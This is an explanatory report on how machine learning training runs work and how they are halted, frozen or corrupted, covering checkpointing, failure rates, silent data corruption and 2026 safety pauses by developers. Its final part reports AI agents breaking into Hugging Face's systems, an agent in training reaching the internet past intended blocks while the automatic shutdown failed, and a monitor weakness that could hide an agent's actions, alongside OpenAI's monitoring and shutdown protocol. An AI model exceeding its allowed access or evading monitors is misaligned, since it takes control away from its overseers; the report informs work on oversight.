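# Stopping, Freezing and Corrupting the Training of Machine Learning Systems

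## How a training run works and where it can be interrupted

In training, computers adjust the numbers inside a machine learning model, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. A training run is one continuous effort to fit the weights. For the largest models, the first long run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for policymakers.

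A long training run can stop because somebody decides to stop it or because something breaks. Somebody can also lock the weights, so that the model stays in use but learns nothing more. Bad data, faulty arithmetic or altered files can spoil the result while training continues. Engineers have dealt with accidental cases for years, but deliberate ones have drawn more attention lately, since OpenAI paused some of its own training in 2026 and some researchers want governments to be able to halt training from outside. Stopping, freezing and corrupting a run all act on one small operation that the run repeats many thousands of times.

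### One update, step by step

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes a fairly small run of 100,000 steps on 64 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most of the work). At each step, every GPU receives 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The batch, which is all the data used in one step, therefore contains 2,097,152 tokens.

In the forward pass, the model uses its current weights to compute a probability for every possible next token at each position in the batch's text. The loss measures how poor those predictions were. For language models, it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the batch. A probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

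The backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse. For each weight it computes how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. These slopes together are the gradient, and the simplest form of training uses them like this:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(t)

Here t counts the steps, w(t) is the full list of weights before step t, and g(t) is the gradient from that step's batch, with one number for each weight. The Greek letter η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets how far the weights move. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the minus sign moves the weights towards lower loss. Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and η is 0.0003. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.0006 = 0.4994. Developers usually change η on a schedule. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, η stays at 0.0003 for a long stable stage and then falls to a tenth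 of that. The full schedule covers 95,368 steps.

Most large runs use a richer rule. Developers of language models now mostly choose optimizers (the procedures that apply the update) from a family called Adam, as *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on saving the state of a run, points out. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, m(t) for past gradients and v(t) for their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, its update is

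w(t+1) = w(t) − η·m(t)/√v(t)

The averages and the step counters make up the optimizer state. This state carries the effect of old gradients forward, so one bad gradient keeps pushing the weights for some steps after its batch, and a run that loses its averages does not resume exactly where it stopped. *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without them.

The timing of an interruption within a step also matters. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), which analyzes how runs save their state, points out that weights and optimizer state stay constant through the forward and backward passes and change only when the optimizer applies the update. Stopping a run before the update therefore loses the computation done so far in that step but leaves the weights at w(t).

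### Why one chip can hold up all the others

The largest models do not fit on one chip, and neither do their data. The chips therefore divide the work and exchange results at every step. In the plainest arrangement, data parallelism, each of K groups of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The groups then average what they have:

g(t) = [g₁(t) + g₂(t) + … + g_K(t)] / K

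Every group of chips applies the same averaged gradient, so their copies of the model stay identical. Very large models must also be split, with different layers or parts of layers on different chips, so those chips must also exchange data during the forward and backward passes.

The sum needs a contribution from every chip, so if one chip dies before it delivers its part, the rest reach the exchange and wait. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe the usual practice from their work at Meta, where every GPU has to be healthy at the same time and, when one fails, all of them go back to the last saved state. The GPUs also have to rebuild their connections, since the communication software usually needs a fixed list of members from the start. A slow chip also delays the run, though less severely, because each exchange can't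 finish until the last chip joins.

Failures are frequent in large training runs. Training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, a language model, used about 16,000 GPUs and was interrupted more than 400 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *FailBench* (2026), a study of crash tolerance, takes the count from Meta's own account. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. Their remedy is to let the healthy copies of the model continue while the broken one restarts. The stall therefore comes from the common design, and engineers can partly remove it.

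Averaging also spreads a wrong gradient to every copy, an effect that is easier to miss. Dividing by K dilutes the error, but every copy receives what remains, so the copies agree with one another while all being slightly wrong. If the bad value is "not a number", the computer's result for an impossible operation such as zero divided by zero, the average is not a number either, and the run breaks visibly. A wrong number that looks plausible gives no such warning. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), on the system behind a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs, lists "not a number" values and hanging jobs among the common failures.

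### From raw data to updates after release

A finished system comes out of a chain of stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes six:

1. Data collection and curation: developers gather, clean and filter the examples.
2. Pre-training: the long first run on very large amounts of varied data, which yields a "base model".
3. Post-training: shorter runs that refine the base model, by fine-tuning on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning (RL), in which rewards for good outputs steer the updates.
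4. System integration: developers add filters, a chat interface, tools and other software.
5. Deployment and release.
6. Monitoring and updates after release.

The weights change in the second and third stages, and in the sixth if the developer trains the model further. Continual learning means updating a model from new data after people have begun to use it. A developer can also keep a released model current without changing its weights, by connecting it to a database of recent facts. Ordinary use of a model, called inference, needs only the forward pass.

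The stages are less distinct in practice than the list suggests, and many developers add "mid-training" between pre-training and post-training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents the whole sequence for an openly released model with 375 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Pre-training covered 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data and increased the amount of text the model can handle at once. The team then trained five specialists from the same starting point, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to decline to answer). It merged their weights into one model, which takes a few minutes, and finished with fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days of running time.

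Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) formally defines language model training as a sequence of such phases. An error introduced during pre-training is therefore passed on to later stages, although later training may weaken it. The end of a stage is also a convenient place to stop, because the team saves the model there anyway and has to decide what to do next.

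The stages also matter to anyone who wants to stop training from outside. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat the ability to restrict training, post-training and inference as separate capacities. They point out that if a dangerous model already exists, restricting training comes too late, and its use has to be controlled instead.

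### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run's state from which training can resume. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give an inventory for a model of 166.7 billion parameters:

| Part of the checkpoint | Size (GiB) |
|---|---|
| Weights, at full precision | 621.10 |
| Adam's running average of gradients | 621.10 |
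| Adam's running average of squared gradients | 621.10 |
| Everything else | under 0.1 |
| Total | 1,863.33 |

Each of the three big arrays takes four bytes per parameter, so two thirds of the checkpoint is optimizer state, which people don't need if they only want to use the model. The final weights of the 375-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* take up 758 GB, or roughly two bytes per parameter, compared with twelve in the checkpoint above. Someone who downloads only the weights can run the model or start fine-tuning it, but cannot continue the original run exactly.

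"Everything else" is tiny but important. It includes the step and token counters, the configuration, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. Without the position, a resumed run would skip some examples or train on them twice.

With all of it, a run can return to an earlier point almost perfectly. *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on adjusting the learning rate automatically, tested this by multiplying the learning rate η by eight and then doing a rollback (returning to an earlier checkpoint and discarding what came after). The restored run drew identical data samples and followed the undisturbed one to within 3 parts in 10 million. The paper's models have at most a billion parameters, so the experiment shows that the method works but is weaker evidence of how smoothly it goes on a hundred thousand chips.

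### Halting, freezing and corrupting

The three kinds of interference differ in how they affect the update rule. Halting a run means that no further g(t) is computed, so the weights stay where the last completed step left them. Freezing a model means keeping it in use while some or all of its weights stay fixed. A system may still compute a gradient for a frozen weight, but it does not apply the update, so w(t+1) = w(t). With Adam, the optimizer has to skip the frozen weight altogether, because even with a gradient of zero, the running averages from earlier steps would keep moving it.

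Corruption leaves the machinery running and makes its result wrong. In many cases one can write it as

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·[g(t) + e(t)]

where e(t) is the difference between the gradient that the run used and the one its developer intended. Faulty hardware can produce e(t), and so can data poisoning, the placing of examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developer does not want. Alternatively, somebody may alter a saved file, in which case the next update starts from the wrong w(t).

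These causes require different checks. Repeating the step on working hardware exposes a chip's miscalculation because the result changes, but if the data were bad, it reproduces the unwanted update exactly.

The categories overlap. A wrong value can halt a run by crashing it, and a halted run leaves behind a frozen model that people may go on using. It also helps to sort cases by whether the act is authorised, whether it is reversible, and whether it is immediately noticeable.

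Whether a halt is authorised depends partly on who is asked. A pause by the developer itself is clearly authorised. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while smaller ones went ahead. Staff could see the halt immediately, while outsiders learned of it from the company. A government order to shut off chips would have legal authority even if the developer objected. Barnett and colleagues also review a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. One government would authorise the sabotage, and the other would consider it an attack.

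Halts are generally the easiest to reverse. OpenAI paused RL training again in September and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and the chips can normally lift a freeze just as easily. Some researchers want a freeze that is harder to lift, so that nobody could fine-tune a released model towards dangerous abilities, but Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of the technology for this as low.

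Undoing a corruption requires a copy of the model from before it happened. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that an error in splitting the data affected part of the fine-tuning of *Evon*, a model for Indian languages. The developers had an earlier copy, so they discarded the affected continuation and rebuilt the stage. The error was an accident, not an attack, and was unauthorised only in the sense that no one chose it.

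| Kind | Example | Authorised? | Reversible? | Shows at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | OpenAI's two-week pause in RL training | Yes | Yes | Yes, to staff |
| Freeze | A released model that gets new facts from a database while its weights stay fixed | Yes | Yes, for whoever can train it | Not from its answers alone |
| Corruption | A chip that returns wrong results without an error message | No | If a clean checkpoint survives | Often not |

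The defect in the last row is troublesome because it can go unnoticed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran identical training on healthy machines and on machines with real defects of this kind. During pre-training, the loss stayed similar while the weights on the two sets of machines diverged, so a team watching only the loss curve would have had little reason to stop.

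Such a delay makes an error harder to reverse. The system in *SOLAR* keeps two checkpoints and saves a new one every 1,000 updates. That is enough if somebody notices the error within minutes, but after 2,000 updates both checkpoints date from after the error and no clean copy remains. Keeping more checkpoints makes it possible to return to an earlier point but takes more storage, nearly two tebibytes per checkpoint for a model of the size that Tao and colleagues describe. Even then, a rollback discards all the good training since the error along with the bad.

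## Stopping a run and resuming it from a checkpoint

How much training a rollback discards depends on when the team last saved a usable checkpoint and how soon somebody notices a problem. A planned stop can discard almost nothing. A crash usually discards minutes or hours of training, and an error that goes unnoticed for weeks can discard most of the run.

### Planned stops and crashes

A training job consists of many processes on many machines. Usually one main process drives each GPU, while helper processes fetch data and write checkpoints. A program called the scheduler reserves machines for each job. To stop the job, operators have to end all its processes and keep the scheduler from restarting them. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter Korean language model on a 504-GPU cluster, where the software automatically restarted failed jobs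 after about 10 minutes.

RL jobs have more parts to stop. In the *Belayer* (2026) experiments, some GPUs ran the model to produce attempts at a task, others updated the weights, and a separate machine hosted the environments in which the model repaired software. Ending only the update processes would stop the weights from changing but could leave the model working in those environments.

In an orderly stop, the job finishes its current step, writes a checkpoint and exits. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) attributes the smaller losses in a later run of a 123-billion-parameter model to this feature and more frequent saves. Even without this feature, operators can reduce losses by stopping a run shortly after a save. Operators on Lablup's cluster who did so lost three to six minutes of training, while crashes late in the interval between saves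 lost two to three hours.

Planned stops are routine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that 9,582 incidents (17.3%) in three months of records from the company's clusters were deliberate restarts to change code or data. The engineers keep the machines and their software in place during such a restart, which took 46 to 65 seconds in their tests, compared with 7 to 13 minutes for sending the whole job back to the queue. They hold changes that are not urgent until the next crash, for up to 24 hours. A developer that pauses for safety reasons can use the same procedure, so the pause delays the run and leaves chips idle but loses hardly any finished training.

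After a crash, engineers first have to find the broken machine. When a failure produces a clear error message, ByteDance's engineers usually detect it in about a minute and locate it in 2 to 15 minutes. A job that hangs is harder to diagnose because it logs nothing until a time limit expires, commonly after 30 or 60 minutes. The engineers therefore compare what all the processes are doing and remove the whole group of machines that contains the processes behaving differently from the rest. In a typical group of eight, six or seven machines are healthy, but the engineers remove them all because restarting quickly matters more than an exact diagnosis while thousands of GPUs are idle.

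Restarting also adds fixed delays, which Salpekar and colleagues measured at Meta. Getting machines from the company's pool can take five minutes, unless spares are ready. Rebuilding the connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to prepare data and compile code again.

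### What has to be restored

When the processes end, everything in the GPUs' memory is lost. A full checkpoint restores the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. It does not restore the connections between processes, which *FFTrainer* (2025) calls the network state, so the new set of machines has to rebuild them.

Salpekar and colleagues save the parts of a checkpoint at different rates. The weights and optimizer state are the same in every copy of the model, so only one copy writes them to permanent storage, every 100 steps. Each copy has its own position in the data, so they save all the positions in one small file at every step. A copy that has crashed can then fetch the current weights from a working copy and its own position from the file. They require the run to train on every batch exactly once.

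With all of this in place, a repeated stretch of training can match the original exactly. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, fixed the random seeds and the order of the data on a single GPU, and the weights of two fault-free runs were identical. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes test it by going back several steps and checking that the new loss curve matches the old one bit for bit. To get exact repetition on a single server, Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off some optimisations that make training faster.

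### Saving while training continues

With synchronous checkpointing, all GPUs wait until the files are in storage. With asynchronous checkpointing, each GPU copies its state into its host machine's main memory, and the host writes the files while the GPU continues training. The copying can overlap with the next forward and backward passes because they don't change the weights. Only the update that follows has to wait for the copy to finish.

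ByteDance's engineers compared synchronous and asynchronous saving on a model with 256 billion parameters, using up to 16,384 GPUs. A synchronous save stopped training for about 13 seconds, while their asynchronous save stopped it for 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. When they saved after every step, computing efficiency fell to about 43% of normal with the synchronous method but stayed above 99% with the asynchronous one.

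Many systems keep working during a save, but more slowly than normal. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) uses ω (omega) for the share of normal work that continues during a save of length C, so the time lost is (1 − ω)·C. A save that takes several minutes may therefore delay the run by only a few seconds. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) counts only those "exposed" seconds as time lost to the save.

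The drawback is that the newest checkpoint exists only in memory for a while and can be lost if its machine fails. ByteDance's system keeps a second copy on another machine, outside the group that engineers would remove together after a fault. Saxena and colleagues note that a team may also discover an error during a save, which makes that checkpoint unusable. Even a team that finds every error quickly therefore needs at least two checkpoints.

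### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often takes more writing time but reduces the work that must be repeated if the run stops. The usual compromise is the Young–Daly rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. T. Daly refined in 2006. Saxena and colleagues give a short derivation.

Let δ be the time that training stands still for each save, M the mean time between failures, and τ the interval between saves. In a period of length M the run makes about M/τ saves, which cost δ each. Then it fails, on average halfway between two saves, and loses τ/2 of work. Dividing both costs by M gives the share of time lost:

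overhead = δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where −δ/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0. Solving for τ gives

τ = √(2δM)

At this interval the two terms are equal and the overhead is √(2δ/M). For M = 180 minutes, which is close to the failure rate of Llama 3, the results are:

| Write cost δ | Best interval τ | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Overhead |
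|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 26.8 minutes | 7.5% | 7.5% | about 15% |
| 0.2 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 2.4% | 2.4% | about 5% |

Making saves ten times faster thus cuts the overhead only by a factor of about three. Restart time adds to the overhead, whatever the interval. A restart of 10 minutes adds 10/180, or 5.6%, which is more than the whole overhead in the second row. Daly's version allows for this time and lengthens the interval slightly. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) gives it as τ = √(2(M + D + R)δ) + δ, where R is the recovery time and D is any other downtime. With δ = 2 minutes and D + R = 10 minutes, the interval is about 30 minutes instead of 27.

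Such precision matters little, because the overhead changes slowly near its minimum. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the overhead by only a quarter. On Lablup's cluster, M was 56.2 hours and δ was about 18 seconds for most of the run. The rule gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the team saved every 133.5 minutes. The overhead was an estimated 2.2% of training time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. The best interval may be even shorter than 45 minutes, because Lablup estimated δ from how long the writes to storage took, and the GPUs may have resumed work before the writes ended.

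This team lost more time waiting for restarts than it lost in discarded training. A crash or other abnormal stop discarded 0.98 hours of training on average, but the run then stood still for a median of 1.9 hours when the automatic restart worked and 3.3 hours when people had to restart it. One manual restart took 53 hours. Loading the checkpoint and the data accounted for about half an hour of the wait. The job also needed 60 of the 63 servers to be healthy at once. After one hardware replacement, automatic restarts failed for hours because the GPUs' licences had not been renewed.

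The rule becomes unreliable at the largest scale because it requires δ and the restart time to be small compared with M. *PHOENIX* (2026) works through Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If each step takes 20 seconds and the run saves every 100 steps, the saves are 33 minutes apart. The average failure would then require a 10-minute restart and 16.7 minutes of repeated training, a total of 26.7 minutes, which is longer than the 18 minutes between failures. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that 44% of the time would be useful, but they subtract only the 10-minute restart from each 18 minutes. Counting the repeated training would lower the estimate.

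More frequent saves would help somewhat. With M = 18 minutes and δ = 0.2 minutes, the rule gives an interval of 2.7 minutes and an overhead of 15%. Saves that take two minutes give the same overhead at M = 180 minutes, because the overhead depends only on the ratio of δ to M. Restarts would still be long, which is the main argument for Meta's alternative, in which the healthy copies of the model keep training while a broken one recovers. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this would raise useful time to 80%. They base the figure on a single test with 98,000 GPUs, in which they deliberately shut down one copy and measured about three minutes of complete standstill. In longer tests on 256 GPUs, the training loss fluctuated as copies dropped out and rejoined, but the model suffered no lasting harm.

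### Interruptions in published runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), still the usual reference point, describes a training run that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. More than 90% of the elapsed time still went into useful training.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show higher shares. ByteDance describes two jobs on 9,600 GPUs. One spent three months training an ordinary ("dense") model, and the other spent one month training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Salpekar and colleagues describe a job that Meta runs repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. The averages in the fourth column are calculated from the published counts, assuming that each of Meta's servers holds eight GPUs.

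| Run | GPUs | Unplanned interruptions | Average time between them | Useful time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | up to 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 155 in three months | about 14 hours | up to 97% |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 94 in one month | about 8 hours | somewhat lower |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% |

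ByteDance's two jobs used the same number of GPUs, but the mixture-of-experts job failed more often. The engineers attribute this to its many custom optimisations, which made faulty code and restarts more likely. In Meta's job, hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory was the most common hardware cause, at 22.9%.

Meta's individual servers seem to have become more reliable. Llama 3 had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, while Meta's newer 32,000-GPU job had 2.3. But a cluster's failure rate grows with the number of parts. If one part fails every five years on average, 100,000 such parts produce a failure every 26 minutes, which matches the estimate in *MCCL* (2026) that network links alone would stop a job of this size within half an hour. Estimates for this scale are evidently still rough. Scaling up the rate of the 32,000-GPU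 job gives a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes, which would require servers to fail almost three times as often as they did in that job.

The shares of useful time also don't measure speed, so a run with a high share can still be slow. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing programs and network trouble slowed training by about 35% on average. Smaller teams face fewer failures but have less help in dealing with them. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week on a run that used 480 GPUs and had four spare servers ready. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a job that had to be resubmitted by hand after every crash and, once other users had access to the cluster, had to wait in the queue.

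### When corruption is found late

Frequent checkpoints limit the damage from failures that are noticed immediately. Corruption can go unnoticed for much longer, and then the age of the oldest checkpoint matters more than the age of the newest. Suppose a fault corrupts a run on day 30, and the team notices on day 50, stops training, and takes 5 days to diagnose the fault. If the team kept a clean checkpoint from day 30, it can resume from there on day 55. The run is then 25 days late, from 20 days of lost training and 5 days of diagnosis. If the team kept only the last week's checkpoints, all of them contain the corruption, and it has to start from the beginning, 55 days late.

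In general, the delay is the time from the newest clean checkpoint to the discovery, plus the time for diagnosis:

| Checkpoints kept | Newest clean one | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| All, or at least the clean one from day 30 | Day 30 | 25 days |
| One every 10 days, with the day-30 copy saved just after the fault | Day 20 | 35 days |
| The last week's only | None | 55 days |

The middle row shows that a team does not need to keep every checkpoint. Deleting some of the old ones lengthens the delay by at most the gap between two consecutive remaining checkpoints, while deleting them all can mean losing the entire run. This assumes that nobody has altered the stored copies.

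Theorists disagree on whether late discovery of errors should also change how often a team saves. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when errors take longer to detect than the usual interval between saves, the interval should grow to at least the detection time. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Young's formula remains a good approximation however long detection takes. A simple calculation supports the older result. If τ is the interval between saves, an error strikes on average τ/2 after the last clean save, and the run then continues for a time L until somebody notices. The average loss is therefore τ/2 + L. Since L does not depend on τ, it does not change the best interval, but it does determine how far back the stored checkpoints must reach.

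Keeping checkpoints takes a lot of storage. One checkpoint on Lablup's cluster took up about 1.3 terabytes, and the data in storage grew from 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. Keeping one checkpoint a day over the same period would have taken only about 71 terabytes. Saving a model with two trillion parameters every 33 minutes, at twelve bytes per parameter, produces about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) a day, so a developer training a model of that size has to delete most of its checkpoints. A sensible compromise is to keep every recent checkpoint, plus about one a day from the past few weeks and a sparser series back to the start of the run.

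The 20 days in the example are assumed, not measured. At Meta, 37 interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job came from impossible values or silent data corruption, and engineers traced them to seven servers after investigations lasting several hours to several days. These figures include only the cases that somebody noticed. Ma and colleagues found that some machines were healthy at first and began to fail the cloud operator's tests after use in training. The operator could run those tests only when no customer was using the machines, so corruption from such a machine could last as long as the job.

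Before a rollback, the team also has to find the last clean checkpoint. If a faulty chip kept making errors, engineers can retrain from one checkpoint to the next on healthy machines and compare the result with the saved version. The two will match unless the fault had already begun. By halving the remaining period each time, they would need about six tests to search 50 daily checkpoints. But each test repeats a full day of training, so on the original number of chips the search alone could take most of a week.

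## Pauses by developers in 2026 and proposed shutdown laws

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training in 2026 for safety reasons. The companies themselves chose what to pause and when to resume. Members of Congress want to give the US government some of that power, but the best-known bill deals mainly with models that people already use.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down that summer. In July, its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities.

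The pause reported in the press consisted of several stops of different scope. Right after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one. The two-week pause in RL training covered only the latest models meant for release, while the hold on the largest planned run lasted until 28 August, according to the company's later post *Path to Astra*. Many jobs involving Astra or cyber work also had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, with priority given to research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). OpenAI stressed that these stops had not halted research as a whole.

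A job involving Astra had to meet listed security requirements before it could restart, such as stronger isolation for any code that a model had written. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" but named no test or threshold, so an outsider cannot tell what result would have kept the run on hold. The company also wrote of the pause's "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

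Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident, which made it difficult for outsiders to judge the new safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" at a briefing on the day of the announcement, partly because OpenAI had to prepare for the same developments elsewhere. A company that expects its rivals to reach the same point has a reason to keep its own pauses short.

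### The 30-minute rule and the cost of monitoring

The August announcement also contained a rule for stopping jobs in future. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computation to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying.

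If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The burden of proof thus falls on whoever wants to continue, and an unclear case ends in a halt even if nobody has shown that the model did anything dangerous. That seems a sensible default for training, where a stop loses little work if checkpoints are frequent. But the two time limits together mean that a model could act for about an hour before anyone has to stop it, and longer if detection is slow. The rule also depends on people doing what the company expects of them at whatever hour the alert arrives.

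OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between jobs. The percentage is relative to inference, not all training compute, so if inference makes up half of the computation in an RL job, monitoring adds about 10% to the whole job. A company that cannot buy more chips has to run less inference. Every 120 chips then support only 100 chips' worth of monitored inference, a loss of about a sixth.

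The requirement covers RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Before the summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and on models that its own staff used, and had not monitored some jobs with tools.

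### The September stop

The new arrangements partly failed about a month after OpenAI announced them. During a training run, an agent gained limited access to the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's report, adds that the shutdown failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

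If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff took five times as long as it allows. The automatic system may have made the manual one worse, because staff can assume that a run has permission to continue if it hasn't been stopped.

OpenAI's safety case (its argument that the run was acceptable) had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI had therefore resumed training in August based on a partly wrong judgement of its own security.

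This time OpenAI went further and abandoned the affected run for good, even though the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The phrase "with tool-use" may qualify all three activities or only inference. If it qualifies all three, pre-training could have continued, since a model that learns to predict text uses no tools. OpenAI's later account, as The Tribune quotes it, fits this reading somewhat better, because it mentions only RL training and "internal inference" as having resumed. The word "internal" also suggests that customers could use the released models throughout.

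Press reports give different dates for the incident. OpenAI's report gives 20 September, which matches the company's count of 11 days up to the restart on 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated copy, gives 2 September, probably because the last digit of "20" was dropped. The 11 days apparently start when staff stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider pause afterwards, so other jobs may have been paused for less than 11 days.

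Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. It used teams of its own AI agents for the red-teaming, and they found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI publicly disclosed the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

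Independent confirmation was still incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One of them could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

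### Anthropic's pause and the promises behind pauses

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a narrower pause that summer. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. A developer can remove the risky environments and keep training on the rest, so this kind of pause changes what the model learns from more than it delays training.

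Neither company was carrying out a fixed promise with a measurable trigger. OpenAI commits to respond to risks that it judges unacceptable, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a firmer pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

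A serious argument for such a condition is that if a developer without a lead stops alone, a rival may overtake it, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the world is no safer. But when several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so the promise binds none of them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. That turned out to be too strong, since both companies paused some training within months. But the pauses lasted weeks, covered parts of their work, and came after incidents.

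On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea two days later and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill proposes compulsory shutdowns.

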